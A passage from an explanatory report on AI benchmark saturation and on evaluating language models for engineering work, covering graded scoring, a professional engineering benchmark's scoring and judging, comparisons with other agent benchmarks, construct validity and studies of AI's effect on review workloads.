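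They also reran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of work on the command line, with four models, three of which had tied on passes. In a task about speeding up a portfolio calculation, every run by these three passed, but Claude Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9 times and the others' was 1.3 times. The large differences were on individual tasks. Over all 13 tasks, with three attempts at each, measured quantities such as speedup separated only one more pair of models than passes had.

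### How far this suits engineering design

Graded scoring suits design tasks where software can check the constraints and one number describes the quality, such as the weight of a truss or the charging time of a battery. Frontier-Eng has the necessary checks and measurements but reports wins and ranks instead of graded scores.

The score depends heavily on the expert design used as the reference. If the expert's bracket weighed 9.9 kg instead of 5 kg, a 9 kg bracket would get the maximum score of 3. Dong and colleagues therefore want references close to the best known solution and would exclude tasks where the reference barely beats the starting design. New engineering tasks may not have such a reference.

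A more basic difficulty is that a lighter part isn't always better. As in Frontier-Eng's battery task, the formula rewards using up all the margin, but an engineer might accept another 200 g for a part that is easier to inspect or make. A benchmark can add such requirements to the load check or score them separately. Other requirements, such as whether a drawing shows the correct revision, can only be scored as pass or fail.

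Even in Terminal-Bench 2.0, only 18 of the 89 tasks compare a measured quantity with a threshold. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that reports graded with a rubric have no such quantity, but a rubric can still give partial credit. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a rubric-graded test of software engineering, four models' scores spanned 34.8 points, although the same models were within 0.9 points of each other on another coding benchmark. The two tests also used different tasks and harnesses, so partial credit may explain only some of the difference.

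### Harder tests, weights and retirement

Harder questions separate models again, but possibly not for long. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath's hardest tier in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement then reported 98% for that model. An engineering test written by specialists would be expensive to replace every year or sooner.

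Another approach is to keep the existing questions and give more weight to those that separate models. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, score a benchmark's ability to do this as

$$DS=\frac{\sigma}{\bar{s}}\sqrt{q}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the models' scores, $\bar{s}$ is their mean and $q$ is the share of model pairs that differ by more than two points. MATH-500 got 0.16 and AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, got 0.74. Dividing by the mean favours hard tests, because the same spread in points is a larger fraction of a low mean. The two-point threshold also ignores sampling error. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points and any difference between two models exceeds the threshold.

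The 11 models in that study were small or fairly old, and their MATH-500 scores ranged from 49% to 87%. MATH-500 may therefore still be a good way to choose a small model to run on a company's own computers, even though it can't rank the top models.

Qian and colleagues also used their measures to select about 35% of the questions. The smaller tests ranked the models almost as the full tests did, with a correlation of 0.93, but random selections did nearly as well, averaging 0.91. Their selection did make the rankings more stable from one sample of questions to the next.

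Questions that separated models in the past may also be the wrong ones to keep. Liu and colleagues found that the SWE-bench problems that no longer distinguished the top ten agents separated the full range of agents better than the problems that still distinguished the top ten. Weighting problems by how well they separate all models would therefore favour those that no longer help compare the leaders.

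*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) avoids this by using only the top ten scores from the past year. It combines 452 benchmarks and weights each by the product of three factors: how widely those scores spread, how many recent models have a score, and how recent those models are. A benchmark with factors of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.054. As a test saturates, its weight falls towards zero without anyone removing it. The method has a serious drawback for engineering, because a good test of bridge design that few developers report would also get almost no weight. Hudson acknowledges the same problem with specialised financial tests. Score spread can also be noise, particularly on small tests.

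A simpler option is to retire the test. When Artificial Analysis revised its overall index around the time of GPT-5.2, it kept seven existing tests, including HLE and GPQA Diamond, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. None of the seven is in the current index, although a newer version of HLE is. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists six of them as "legacy", along with MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro. Frequent replacement keeps a ranking informative but makes progress over time harder to follow. In 57 reports on major new models, Dong and colleagues found that only a third of the agent results were comparable with those for the same company's previous model.

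Graded credit is probably the best of these remedies for engineering design where a trustworthy measurement exists, because it gets more information from tasks that specialists have already checked. Harder tasks are still needed when the existing ones leave out important parts of the job.

### Uses for a saturated test

A test that every model passes can still serve as a minimum standard. Akhtar and colleagues note that if a test is valid, scores converging near the top may mean that models have mastered the task. Several models now score close to full marks on standard mechanics problems. Their scores don't help an engineer choose between them, but a model that can't reach that level is a poor candidate for structural calculations.

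A test of whether a model can be trusted with calculations that nobody checks needs a strict pass mark and many questions. A model that answers all 200 questions on a test correctly could still fail on up to about 1.5% of similar ones, at 95% confidence, and that may be too many.

Requiring consistency can make an easy test informative again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, arranged in groups of four close variants. The top five models got 96–98% right on single attempts. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants, their average fell to 85.8%, and individual scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Most of the wrong answers involved images, which could matter for reading engineering drawings.

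Saturated tests are also useful for detecting regressions, where a new version of a model is worse at something than the old one. Suppose the old version answered all 200 questions correctly and the new one misses six. If the two versions were equally good, all six differences would favour the same version only about 3% of the time. On a harder test, where each version correctly answers dozens of questions that the other misses, the same six failures could easily go unnoticed. The comparison is less reliable if the models have memorised the questions, because a new version may keep giving the right answers after its ability to work them out has declined.

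Models' solutions may contain information that their scores don't. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) took questions that the best earlier models had all solved and kept only the correct solutions by newer models. Model judges compared these solutions in pairs with those of earlier models, and the researchers used the verdicts to predict how well each new model would do on harder questions. Assuming instead that every new model was as good as the average earlier one gave an error 5.3 times as large. But the method underestimated the first reasoning models, which worked differently from earlier ones. It also depends on seeing a model's reasoning, which companies often hide. Removing the reasoning roughly tripled the error on coding and science questions.

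## Tests built from complete professional engineering assignments

Leading models have much more room to improve on whole engineering assignments than on textbook problems. *Physical-Engineering's Last Exam* (*PLE*), which Google published in October 2026, contains 85 tasks of the kind engineering firms bill for. Thirty are in mechanical engineering, 27 in electrical, 18 in civil and 10 in structural. The best combination of model and harness averaged 50.6%.

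EngDesign and Frontier-Eng put the full specification in the prompt. In *PLE*, the agent has to find the requirements in a project folder of up to 207 files, then deliver the files that a client or contractor would use, such as a signed memo, a calculation workbook or a 3D model.

### Routing services through an equipment hall

One task starts with a 3D model of an equipment hall that has 128 cabinets on the floor and nothing overhead. The agent must add cable trays, busways (enclosed metal bars that carry heavy currents), chilled-water pipes and fire sprinklers to the ceiling space. It has eight input files, including floor plans, equipment schedules, schematics and design codes.

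The agent reads positions from the plans, sizes from the schedules and heights from a section drawing, and decides what to do where the sheets conflict. It then looks for the shortest practical routes that reach every row of cabinets and every cooling unit, avoid the columns and one another, and keep the clearances that the codes require around sprinklers and electrical equipment.

The decisions in an engineering assignment affect one another. According to *91% ≈ 0%？*, an article about *PLE* on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, moving a cable tray to avoid a clash can lengthen the cables enough to invalidate an earlier voltage-drop calculation. The agent then has to repeat a check it had already passed.

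A program checks the finished design model for collisions and measures the routes. A single hard clash or unserved row of cabinets reduces the score to zero. This is harsh but reasonable, because a contractor can't install a pipe and a busway in the same place. However, a design model with one clash scores the same as an empty one.

### Two ways of writing the assignments

Practising engineers recruited by Mercor wrote 44 of the tasks from start to finish. One is the memo with the corrected subtotal of $1,303,717.70. A colleague wants the agent to check one section of a cost estimate before it goes to a surety broker, who arranges the bond that guarantees the work. The agent compares the spreadsheet with a hydraulic report and three drainage sheets from a nine-sheet plan set, then applies the stated pricing rules. The memo must list every changed quantity or price, cite the sheet that supports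 each change and give a new figure for the bond. Each of the 44 tasks is scored with a rubric, and the rubrics average 21.4 criteria.

Engineers and AI agents wrote the other 41 tasks together. An engineer fills in a form that describes the situation, the available files, the goal, the constraints, a way to check the result and the expected output. An agent running Claude Opus 5 then collects real standards, drawings and product data, and builds the project folder. It also writes the grading program and a reference solution.

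Another Claude Opus 5 agent attempts the task, usually three times, without seeing the grader. If its average score is above a target, the first agent reads the record of the attempts, works out what made them easy and revises the task. A separate audit checks the reference answers. Finally, Mercor's engineers review the task and make it harder if they can.

The joint tasks involve more work. They require 4.9 files on average, compared with 1.1 for the tasks engineers wrote alone. Claude Opus 5.5 spent an average of 97 minutes on each joint task and 31 on each of the others.

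### How the score combines safety and cost

A rubric can't reward the cheaper of two designs that both meet every criterion. Han and colleagues therefore score 37 of the joint tasks with a formula that includes the quality of the design:

$$s = 0.4\,p + 0.6\,G\,O'$$

Here $p$ is the share of constraints that the design passes, out of about 30 per task. Some are hard constraints, which concern safety and feasibility, and the rest concern documentation and conventions. $G$ is 1 if the design meets every hard constraint and 0 if it breaks even one. $O'$ measures how good the design is. In tasks that ask for the cheapest compliant design, it comes from the cost $c$:

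$$O = \frac{c_{bound}}{c}, \qquad O' = \frac{O - O_{naive}}{1 - O_{naive}}$$

The bound, $c_{bound}$, is a cost that no compliant design can beat. $O_{naive}$ is the value of $O$ for a compliant design that nobody has tried to improve. The grader sets $O'$ to 0 if it is below 0 and to 1 if it is above 1.

Suppose the naive design costs 150 and the bound is 100, so $O_{naive}$ is 100/150, or 0.667. A compliant design that costs 120 has an $O$ of 100/120, or 0.833. This closes half the gap between 0.667 and 1, so $O'$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. A design that passes 91% of its constraints but breaks a hard one has a $G$ of 0 and scores 0.4 × 0.91 = 0.364, whatever it costs.

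| Design | Constraints passed | All hard constraints met | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a hard constraint | 91% | No | Any | 0.364 |
| Naive | 100% | Yes | 150 | 0.40 |
| Improved | 100% | Yes | 120 | 0.70 |
| As cheap as the bound | 100% | Yes | 100 | 1.00 |

The formula stops an agent from earning credit for savings that make a design unsafe. But it barely distinguishes an unusable design from a naive one that a client could build. A design that meets 29 of 30 constraints but fails a hard one scores 0.387, only 0.013 below the naive design. In the graded score that Dong and colleagues propose, a bracket that fails under its load gets zero. That suits engineering better, but it doesn't show how close a failed design came to passing.

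Full marks may also be impossible. One way to prove a lower bound on cost is to solve the problem with some requirements removed, but every design that meets all the requirements may cost more than that bound. If the cheapest compliant design in the example costs 105, the highest possible score is 0.914. However, a proven bound stays valid when somebody finds a better design, while the expert designs that Dong and colleagues use as references would need updating.

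The other four joint tasks have their own graders. Two are equipment-hall tasks and two are site-layout tasks. An infeasible design can score at most 50% on the site-layout tasks.

### What the models scored

Han and colleagues tested 14 models, most of them in seven harnesses, and ran every task three times for each of the 86 combinations. The agents had no internet access and up to six hours per task. These are the best results for the top ten models:

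| Model | Best harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex (only one tested) | 48.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Antigravity | 45.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Code | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Antigravity | 42.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 34.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | Grok Build (only one tested) | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Code | 28.2% |
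| GLM 5.2 | Codex | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hermes | 14.2% |

The remaining four models scored below 7%. The choice of model affected scores far more than the choice of harness. The best and worst models were 50 points apart, while changing the harness moved a model's score by a median of 3 points.

The order of the top two is less certain than it looks in the table. Claude Opus 5.5 was tested in seven harnesses and GPT-6 Astra in one, and the best of seven noisy averages will usually be higher than a typical one. In Codex, the only harness that both models used, Opus 5.5 scored 49.3%, one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 averaged 48.8% over all seven harnesses. If scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of about 30 points, which is plausible for marks that run from 0% to nearly 100%, the standard error of an 85-task average is about 3.3 points. The difference in cost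 is much clearer. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra cost $9.15 per task and Opus 5.5 cost $35.15.

Across all 86 combinations, 23.2% of runs scored zero. About a quarter of these ended without a gradable file, and most of the others produced files that earned no points. Opus 5.5 in Claude Code scored zero in only 11 of its 255 runs, but it averaged below 50% on 48 of the 85 tasks and above 90% on only seven.

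In that harness, Opus 5.5 scored 69.9% in civil engineering, 50.7% in electrical, 46.6% in structural and 40.5% in mechanical. These differences don't necessarily reflect the model's knowledge of each field. For example, all ten structural tasks are joint tasks, while the other fields include both kinds, which differ in difficulty and scoring.

A model's scores on a single task can vary widely between attempts even when its overall average is stable. When Han and colleagues compared three attempts by Opus 5.5 at the same task in the same harness, the best and worst were at least 30 points apart in 105 of 595 cases. An engineering firm that tries a model on one old project could therefore get a misleading impression of it.

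### The lower figure in press reports

雷峰网 gives 48.3%, not 50.6%, as the score of Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. Both figures are correct. The lower one covers only the 56 tasks that Google is keeping private, and the higher one covers all 85. (GPT-6 Astra's score on all 85 tasks also happens to be 48.3%.)

Together, the two figures give the average for the 29 public tasks:

$$\frac{85 \times 50.6 - 56 \times 48.3}{29} \approx 55.0$$

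This model therefore scored almost 7 points higher on the public tasks than on the private ones. Leaked questions probably don't explain the gap, because Google ran the tests before it released the public tasks. For a new model tested only on the public tasks, 55% is the fair comparison, because comparing it with 50.6% would make the new model look better than it is.

Other groups have begun to use the test. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes running six open models on *PLE* using the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and links to the code. Strong commercial models are expensive to test on *PLE*. Three runs of all 85 tasks with Opus 5.5 in Claude Code cost about $4,400, at $17.18 per attempt.

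### Most constraints met, most designs unusable

On the joint tasks, the parts of Opus 5.5's deliverables met 91% of their constraints on average, but only 41.3% of the parts met every hard constraint. Each of the others had at least one fault that made it unsafe or infeasible.

雷峰网 attributes this gap to constraints that depend on one another. In a cooling system, for example, a narrower pipe costs less but resists the flow more, so the system may need a stronger pump, whose cost cancels the saving. Such conflicts are common in engineering and probably cause some of the failures.

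But unconnected mistakes could produce the same gap. If a model had a 91% chance of meeting each constraint, independently of the others, it would meet all of nine hard constraints 43% of the time and all of ten 39% of the time. Simple slips could therefore explain the 41.3% if each part had nine or ten hard constraints. Han and colleagues don't report how many of the constraints are hard, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right. The answer matters because a final check against a list would catch many simple slips, but if each repair breaks something else, the agent has to rework the whole design.

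The two percentages also help explain the model's average of 48.0% on the joint tasks. Passing 91% of the constraints is worth about 36 points (0.4 × 91). Designs that were both compliant and better than the naive one added only about 12 points out of a possible 60. This is a rough estimate, because four of the tasks use other scoring rules. About three-quarters of the score is credit for passing individual checks, which a design can earn even if nobody could build it. The 41.3% is probably more useful to a firm that wants to use such designs.

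### Building the tasks with a contestant

Claude Opus 5 built the joint tasks and helped filter them. As with HLE, filtering against a model lowers scores, so scores on the joint tasks depend partly on the target that the designers chose for the solver to miss. Han and colleagues don't state that target.

The filter is probably not the main reason for the low scores, though. Opus 5.5 in Claude Code averaged 53.1% on the tasks that engineers wrote alone, which did not go through the filter. That is only 5 points more than on the joint tasks. The two sets use different scoring rules, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the assignments are themselves hard.

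A bigger concern is that the agent could make tasks harder by changing the objective or adding constraints to the grader. Each extra hard constraint gives a model another way to fail, so a task can become harder just by having more of them. Han and colleagues ruled out vague instructions and hidden traps, and required every constraint to have a source. Even so, filtering for difficulty tends to keep tasks with faulty graders, as HLE's filter kept questions with wrong answer keys, and they don't estimate how many faults remain after the audit and the engineers' review. Outsiders can check the 29 public tasks for faults.

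It isn't clear whether Claude's part in building the tasks helped or hurt Claude models. Filtering against Opus 5 removes tasks it does well on, which may also lower the scores of related models that share its strengths. But folders and instructions written by a Claude model may be easier for another Claude model to follow. Building some tasks with a different company's model would be a good test of this.

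### Does the judge favour its own work?

Claude Opus 5.5, the highest-scoring model, also graded every model's work against the rubrics, as well as some written parts of 12 joint tasks. When Han and colleagues had Opus 5.5's own work regraded, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon each matched about 96% of Opus 5.5's second-pass verdicts.

High agreement is less impressive when most items have the same answer, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

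$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if two judges gave passes and fails at random in the same proportions. Kappa was 0.90 for both judges, which is strong agreement by the usual standards and implies that chance agreement was around 55%. Roughly one verdict in 22 is still in dispute, or about one per rubric.

The researchers found a slight family bias. When Gemini replaced Opus 5.5 as the judge on the 44 rubric tasks in Claude Code, Gemini 4 Argon's score rose 2.3 points more than Opus 5.5's. This figure combines any bias Opus 5.5 has toward itself with any Gemini has toward itself, and the experiment can't separate the two. A stricter judge doesn't affect the result as long as it is equally strict with both models.

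A bias of 2.3 points on 44 tasks averages out to about 1.2 points over all 85. Opus 5.5 beat Gemini 4 Argon by 7.4 points in this harness, so self-preference can't explain that lead. Its lead over GPT-6 Astra was only one point in the harness they shared, so even a small bias could change the order. Nobody measured how the judge treated GPT-6 Astra's work.

Opus 5.5 gave its own work lower marks than either of the other judges did. Its overall average rose by 0.9 points with Gemini 4 Argon as the judge and by 2.1 points with Claude Opus 5. Changing the judge can therefore move a published score by about as much as changing the harness, so future scores will be comparable with these only if the judge stays the same.

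Using several judges can reduce the influence of any one model. Mercor lists a contract-editing test, RedlineBench, that uses a panel of three. A panel won't correct mistakes that all its members make, so human engineers should also mark a sample of the work. Han and colleagues don't report such a check.

Google also has an interest in the results, since it made the test and sells the Gemini models. Its best model came fourth, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. But Google plans to run other developers' agents on the private tasks for a public leaderboard, and those developers will have to trust a competitor to treat them fairly.

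### A 50% score without a human comparison

Han and colleagues don't report how a human engineer or the reference solutions score under the formula. Without either score for comparison, 50% doesn't mean that a model is half as good as an engineer or that it completed half of the jobs.

An experienced engineer might not score close to 100%. A rubric with 21 criteria can include details that a competent engineer would leave out, and even the prize-winning human solutions in EngiBench averaged 8.7 out of 10. Few engineers would keep refining a design until its cost approached a theoretical minimum, because their time also costs money.

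The formula could rank a careful engineer below the model. Suppose an engineer produced a safe, compliant but unoptimised design for every joint task whose baseline is a naive design. The engineer would average 40% on those tasks, while Opus 5.5 averaged 48% across all joint tasks. Yet a client could build everything the engineer designed, compared with about 41% of the parts the model designed.

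The comparison with human work also lacks information about time and cost. Opus 5.5 took 63 minutes per task on average, but the paper doesn't report how long an engineer would need. Engineers were paid an average of $4,663 for writing a task and $3,157 for validating and hardening a joint one, but these payments don't indicate the time or cost of completing a task, which is different work.

A small human trial would fill most of these gaps. Engineers could attempt perhaps 20 of the tasks with the same files and a time limit, and the same graders could mark their work. Google has already paid engineers about $335,000 to prepare the test, so the trial would probably add modestly to the expense. Until then, *PLE* is a good way to compare models and track their progress, but not to measure how close they are to professional standards.

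### GDPval and APEX-Agents

Unlike *PLE*, OpenAI's GDPval compares models with human professionals. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations supplied its assignments, and experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. A score of 50% means that the experts prefer the model's work half of the time, so the two are level. But an expert may prefer a well-presented report and miss an error that a calculation would expose.

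GDPval also has few tasks in any one field. Mercor ran 213 of its 220 tasks, leaving out seven that needed a judge to assess video or archive files. The full set averages five tasks per occupation, so a single result changes an occupation's score by 20 points. This makes GDPval a weak measure of how well a model does a particular kind of engineer's work.

Mercor's version of GDPval uses Gemini 3 Flash Preview instead of human experts to grade the work, and it reports a mean score instead of a win rate. Two figures labelled "GDPval" can therefore measure different things, and only the original method directly compares a model with a professional.

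APEX-Agents, Mercor's own test, has 240 assignments in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, but none in engineering. It is still a useful comparison because *PLE* borrowed its task format and rubric style. A model judge marks the work against criteria that experts wrote.

| Test | Tasks | Engineering content | Who marks the work | What the work is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
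| *PLE* | 85 | All tasks | Programs and Claude Opus 5.5 | Project requirements and, in many design tasks, a minimum cost |
| GDPval | 220 | About five tasks per occupation | Human experts | A professional's work |
| APEX-Agents | 240 | None | A model judge | Expert-written criteria |

Scores on APEX-Agents are much higher. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 first at 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 second at 73.5%, each with a margin of error of almost 5 points. On the *PLE* tasks that engineers wrote alone, which have the same kind of rubric, Opus 5.5 scored 53.1%. The assignments, harnesses and judges all differ, and the *PLE* rubrics may also be stricter, so the gap of about 20 points doesn't establish that models are worse at engineering than at office work.

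The differences between models are more informative, because each test gives every model the same tasks. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 67.8% on APEX-Agents, less than 6 points behind Opus 5.5, but the later Gemini 3.8 Flash was 22 points behind on *PLE*. A cheaper model that does almost as well as the best ones on financial and legal assignments may therefore be a poor choice for engineering.

Tests of this kind cover only part of the engineering profession. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks to the occupations in O*NET, the US government's occupational database. It counts 19 of the 56 architecture and engineering occupations as covered, compared with 29 of the 36 in computing and mathematics. The count is generous, because an occupation needs only five prompts for one of its tasks to qualify.

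## Why a score may not predict performance in engineering practice

Suppose a structural engineering firm wants a language model to check its calculations before a licensed engineer signs them. The firm picks a model with a high score on an engineering benchmark and concludes that the model can check them safely. Whether the score supports that conclusion depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that people use it to measure.

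The idea of construct validity comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for qualities such as personality that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) lists several components of construct validity, three of which matter most to the firm. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the ability, ecological validity if it resembles the conditions of real work, and predictive validity if its scores forecast later results.

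### Would a high scorer make a good checker?

An engineer checking a structural calculation repeats the arithmetic, but also confirms that the loads are the ones the building code requires, that the calculation matches the current drawings, that the theory suits the structure and that the connections can carry the forces they receive. A benchmark of beam problems covers only the arithmetic and part of the theory, so a model could get full marks without having to notice a missing wind load. Yang and Wang's results for Claude Opus 4.8 also show that solving problems is a different skill from questioning them.

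Working conditions in practice also differ from those in benchmarks. A real calculation can run to hundreds of pages, much of it output from analysis software, and may refer to drawings that changed recently. Nothing in it indicates whether it contains a mistake. A human checker can phone the designer to ask why a column has moved, but most benchmarks give the model a single tidy prompt and no way to ask questions.

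A test has predictive validity if models that score higher on it miss fewer serious errors on later jobs. The firm most needs to know this, and finding out requires following the models' work on those jobs. Good coverage and realistic conditions are reasons to expect a test to predict well, but they don't show that it does. A realistic test with only ten tasks can predict worse than an artificial one.

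### What 29 reviewers found in 445 papers

Many benchmark papers don't address these questions. In a review published in November 2025, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They narrowed these to 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one, and 29 experts recorded how each benchmark worked.

| What the papers did | Share |
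|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Used a contested definition (of those that gave one) | 47.8% |
| Used convenience samples for some or all items | 39.3% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |

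Together, the first two rows mean that only about 41% of the papers (0.782 × 0.522) gave a widely agreed definition. "Reasoning" was the most common subject, and researchers disagree about what it is. "Engineering ability" is just as loosely defined. "Finding errors in calculations for steel-framed buildings" is much easier to define, so a test of it would be easier to judge.

A convenience sample consists of items that were easy to get hold of, such as questions from an existing exam. In the results of a paper by Bean and colleagues, 27% of benchmarks combined convenience samples with other methods and another 12.3% used only convenience samples, although the paper's recommendations give 27% as the share that used them at all. The paper gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't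 predict how a model will cope with awkward numbers. Textbook beam problems that use round numbers for spans and loads have the same weakness.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review is good evidence of common practice in the field, but it leaves out tests from company laboratories and specialist journals. It also stops at 2024, so it doesn't cover newer tests such as *PLE*.

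Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. For a test of structural checking, they would mean:

- defining what counts as a check, stating what the test leaves out and scoring each part separately;
- making sure that a model doesn't lose marks for something else, such as a misplaced field in its answer;
- choosing calculations to represent a defined range of structures;
- stating which items come from older tests or exams, and what weaknesses they bring with them;
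- looking for leaks and keeping some items private;
- reporting the uncertainty in every score;
- studying the models' mistakes to see whether they are really failures of checking;
- explaining why a good score should mean anything on a real job.

They also apply their checklist to GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. They judge it generally valid for measuring how well a model solves such problems, but want a clearer justification when people use it as a test of logical reasoning. The same score can therefore support one claim and not another. For example, a benchmark of beam problems may be valid for the claim that a model can analyse beams.

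### When the question does the engineer's work

One reason for poor transfer is that a benchmark question usually contains decisions that an engineer would have to make or verify. Take a beam that spans 6 m, rests freely on its supports and carries an evenly spread load of 20 kN per metre. The largest bending moment is

$$M = \frac{wL^2}{8} = \frac{20 \times 6^2}{8} = 90 \text{ kN·m}$$

A benchmark question might give the load on a simply supported 6 m beam as 20 kN per metre and ask for the maximum bending moment, which is 90 kN·m. Most models would get this right. In practice, an engineer has to work out the load first. Suppose the 20 kN per metre came from a strip of office floor 4 m wide, with 3 kN/m² for the floor itself and 2 kN/m² for people and furniture. The architect has since turned the room into an archive, where the design load for stored files is 7.5 kN/m². The total is now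 10.5 × 4 = 42 kN per metre, and the moment is 189 kN·m. A model that checks only the original calculation will find no mistake in it and approve a beam designed for less than half the new load.

*PLE* is more realistic in this respect, but its project folders still contain the information the agent needs. On a real job, the archive might be mentioned only in an email that nobody forwarded to the structural engineer.

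### Jobs outside the sample

Most engineering work has no realistic test of this kind. Only 208 of the 923 US occupations on Mercor's benchmark map, which used a language model for the matching, have even one task with five or more prompts. The map shows coverage for 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. Occupations have about 20 listed tasks on average, but the 208 with any coverage have only four or five covered tasks each on average. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

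Mercor sells evaluation data, so it benefits if companies believe that large gaps remain. Its method also tends to find gaps, because Mercor included only benchmarks that require agents to carry out work and that leading models haven't saturated, and capped the number for each family of jobs. Mercor calls the results provisional and acknowledges that a fuller list would raise the coverage. But *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* supports the pattern with a similar mapping, which found that agent benchmarks mostly measure software engineering and have far more examples for computing and mathematical jobs than for office and administrative ones.

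Models may still be good at tasks that the benchmarks don't cover. A model that reads drainage drawings well may also read railway drawings well, but the firm has no score that measures this.

### How an average hides the errors that matter

A benchmark score usually counts every mistake equally, but an engineering firm has to treat some mistakes as more serious than others. Suppose a firm has 1,000 calculations to check, 50 of which contain a serious error. The table compares two invented models against a checker that approves every calculation.

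| Checker | Serious errors caught | Serious errors missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Model A | 25 | 25 | 10 | 96.5% |
| Model B | 48 | 2 | 95 | 90.3% |

By accuracy, Model A is best and Model B is worse than approving everything without checking. But if missing a serious error is as bad as 100 false alarms, Model B is best. Its mistakes are equivalent to 295 false alarms, compared with 2,510 for Model A (25 × 100 + 10) and 5,000 for approving everything. The factor of 100 is arbitrary, and it is surely too low for an error that could bring down a building.

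The share of faulty items in a test also matters, because a model with the same skill will have a smaller share of correct warnings when faults are rare. If half the calculations contained an error, about 91% of Model B's warnings would be right. Only 5% of the firm's calculations contain one, so only 48 of the model's 143 warnings, or 34%, are right. After a few weeks of mostly false warnings, a busy engineer may start to dismiss them all, including the correct ones.

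*PLE* shows that a high score can hide failures in design work. Claude Opus 5.5 met 91% of the constraints on the joint tasks, but most of its parts violated a hard constraint. A high pass@k score, which requires only one of k attempts at a task to succeed, also doesn't help an engineer who has no answer key to identify the successful attempt.

### More output and the same number of reviewers

Engineering practice also involves other people. Clients change their minds, contractors propose substitutes, and the structural engineer has to redo the work and explain it to everybody affected. A licensed engineer takes legal responsibility for the result, which a model can't do. That engineer therefore needs to understand the work well enough to defend it. The model saves time only if reviewing its work is quicker than doing the job without it.

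The best evidence on what happens to that review comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. It followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and compared each one's output before and after they started using AI tools, adjusting for the trend among colleagues whose use didn't change. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and reached about 1.5 times the earlier level as use accumulated. The company approached its overall target after ten months.

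Meanwhile, each reviewer handled about twice as many changes. Automated reviews came to cover more changes than human reviews did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of later fixes, which suggests that the extra code was no worse than before. But a structural engineer who approves work without comment takes a much bigger risk, because a poured foundation can't be reversed in minutes the way a software change can.

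The gains were also concentrated in newer code and barely present in old code, where a developer has to understand years of earlier decisions. Much engineering work involves existing buildings and machines, which present a similar difficulty. AI users' output didn't clearly accelerate after any of three model releases in the period, although two of the models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, were widely regarded as large advances in programming. He and colleagues couldn't see which model each developer used or when they switched, so this is only weak evidence that models with better benchmark scores didn't increase output.

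The company was also an unusually favourable setting for AI, with no limits on use, and He and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. Results in the earlier studies they review range from speedups of 21–56% on isolated tasks to a 19% slowdown among experienced open-source developers.

Pull requests are only a proxy for useful work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. The gain seems to shrink at each step from code to a product that people use.

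There seems to be no published field trial of this kind from a civil, mechanical or electrical engineering firm. The review of earlier research by He and colleagues mentions writing and customer support as well as programming, but no other branch of engineering. The software results show that a gain in one part of a job can create a bottleneck in another, but they can't be used to estimate how large either effect would be in a structural design office.

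### When employers mark the work

Some organisations have tested models on their own work. Epoch AI built a set of tasks from its daily work, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October test in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data tools and research planning. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee, and got one attempt without human help.

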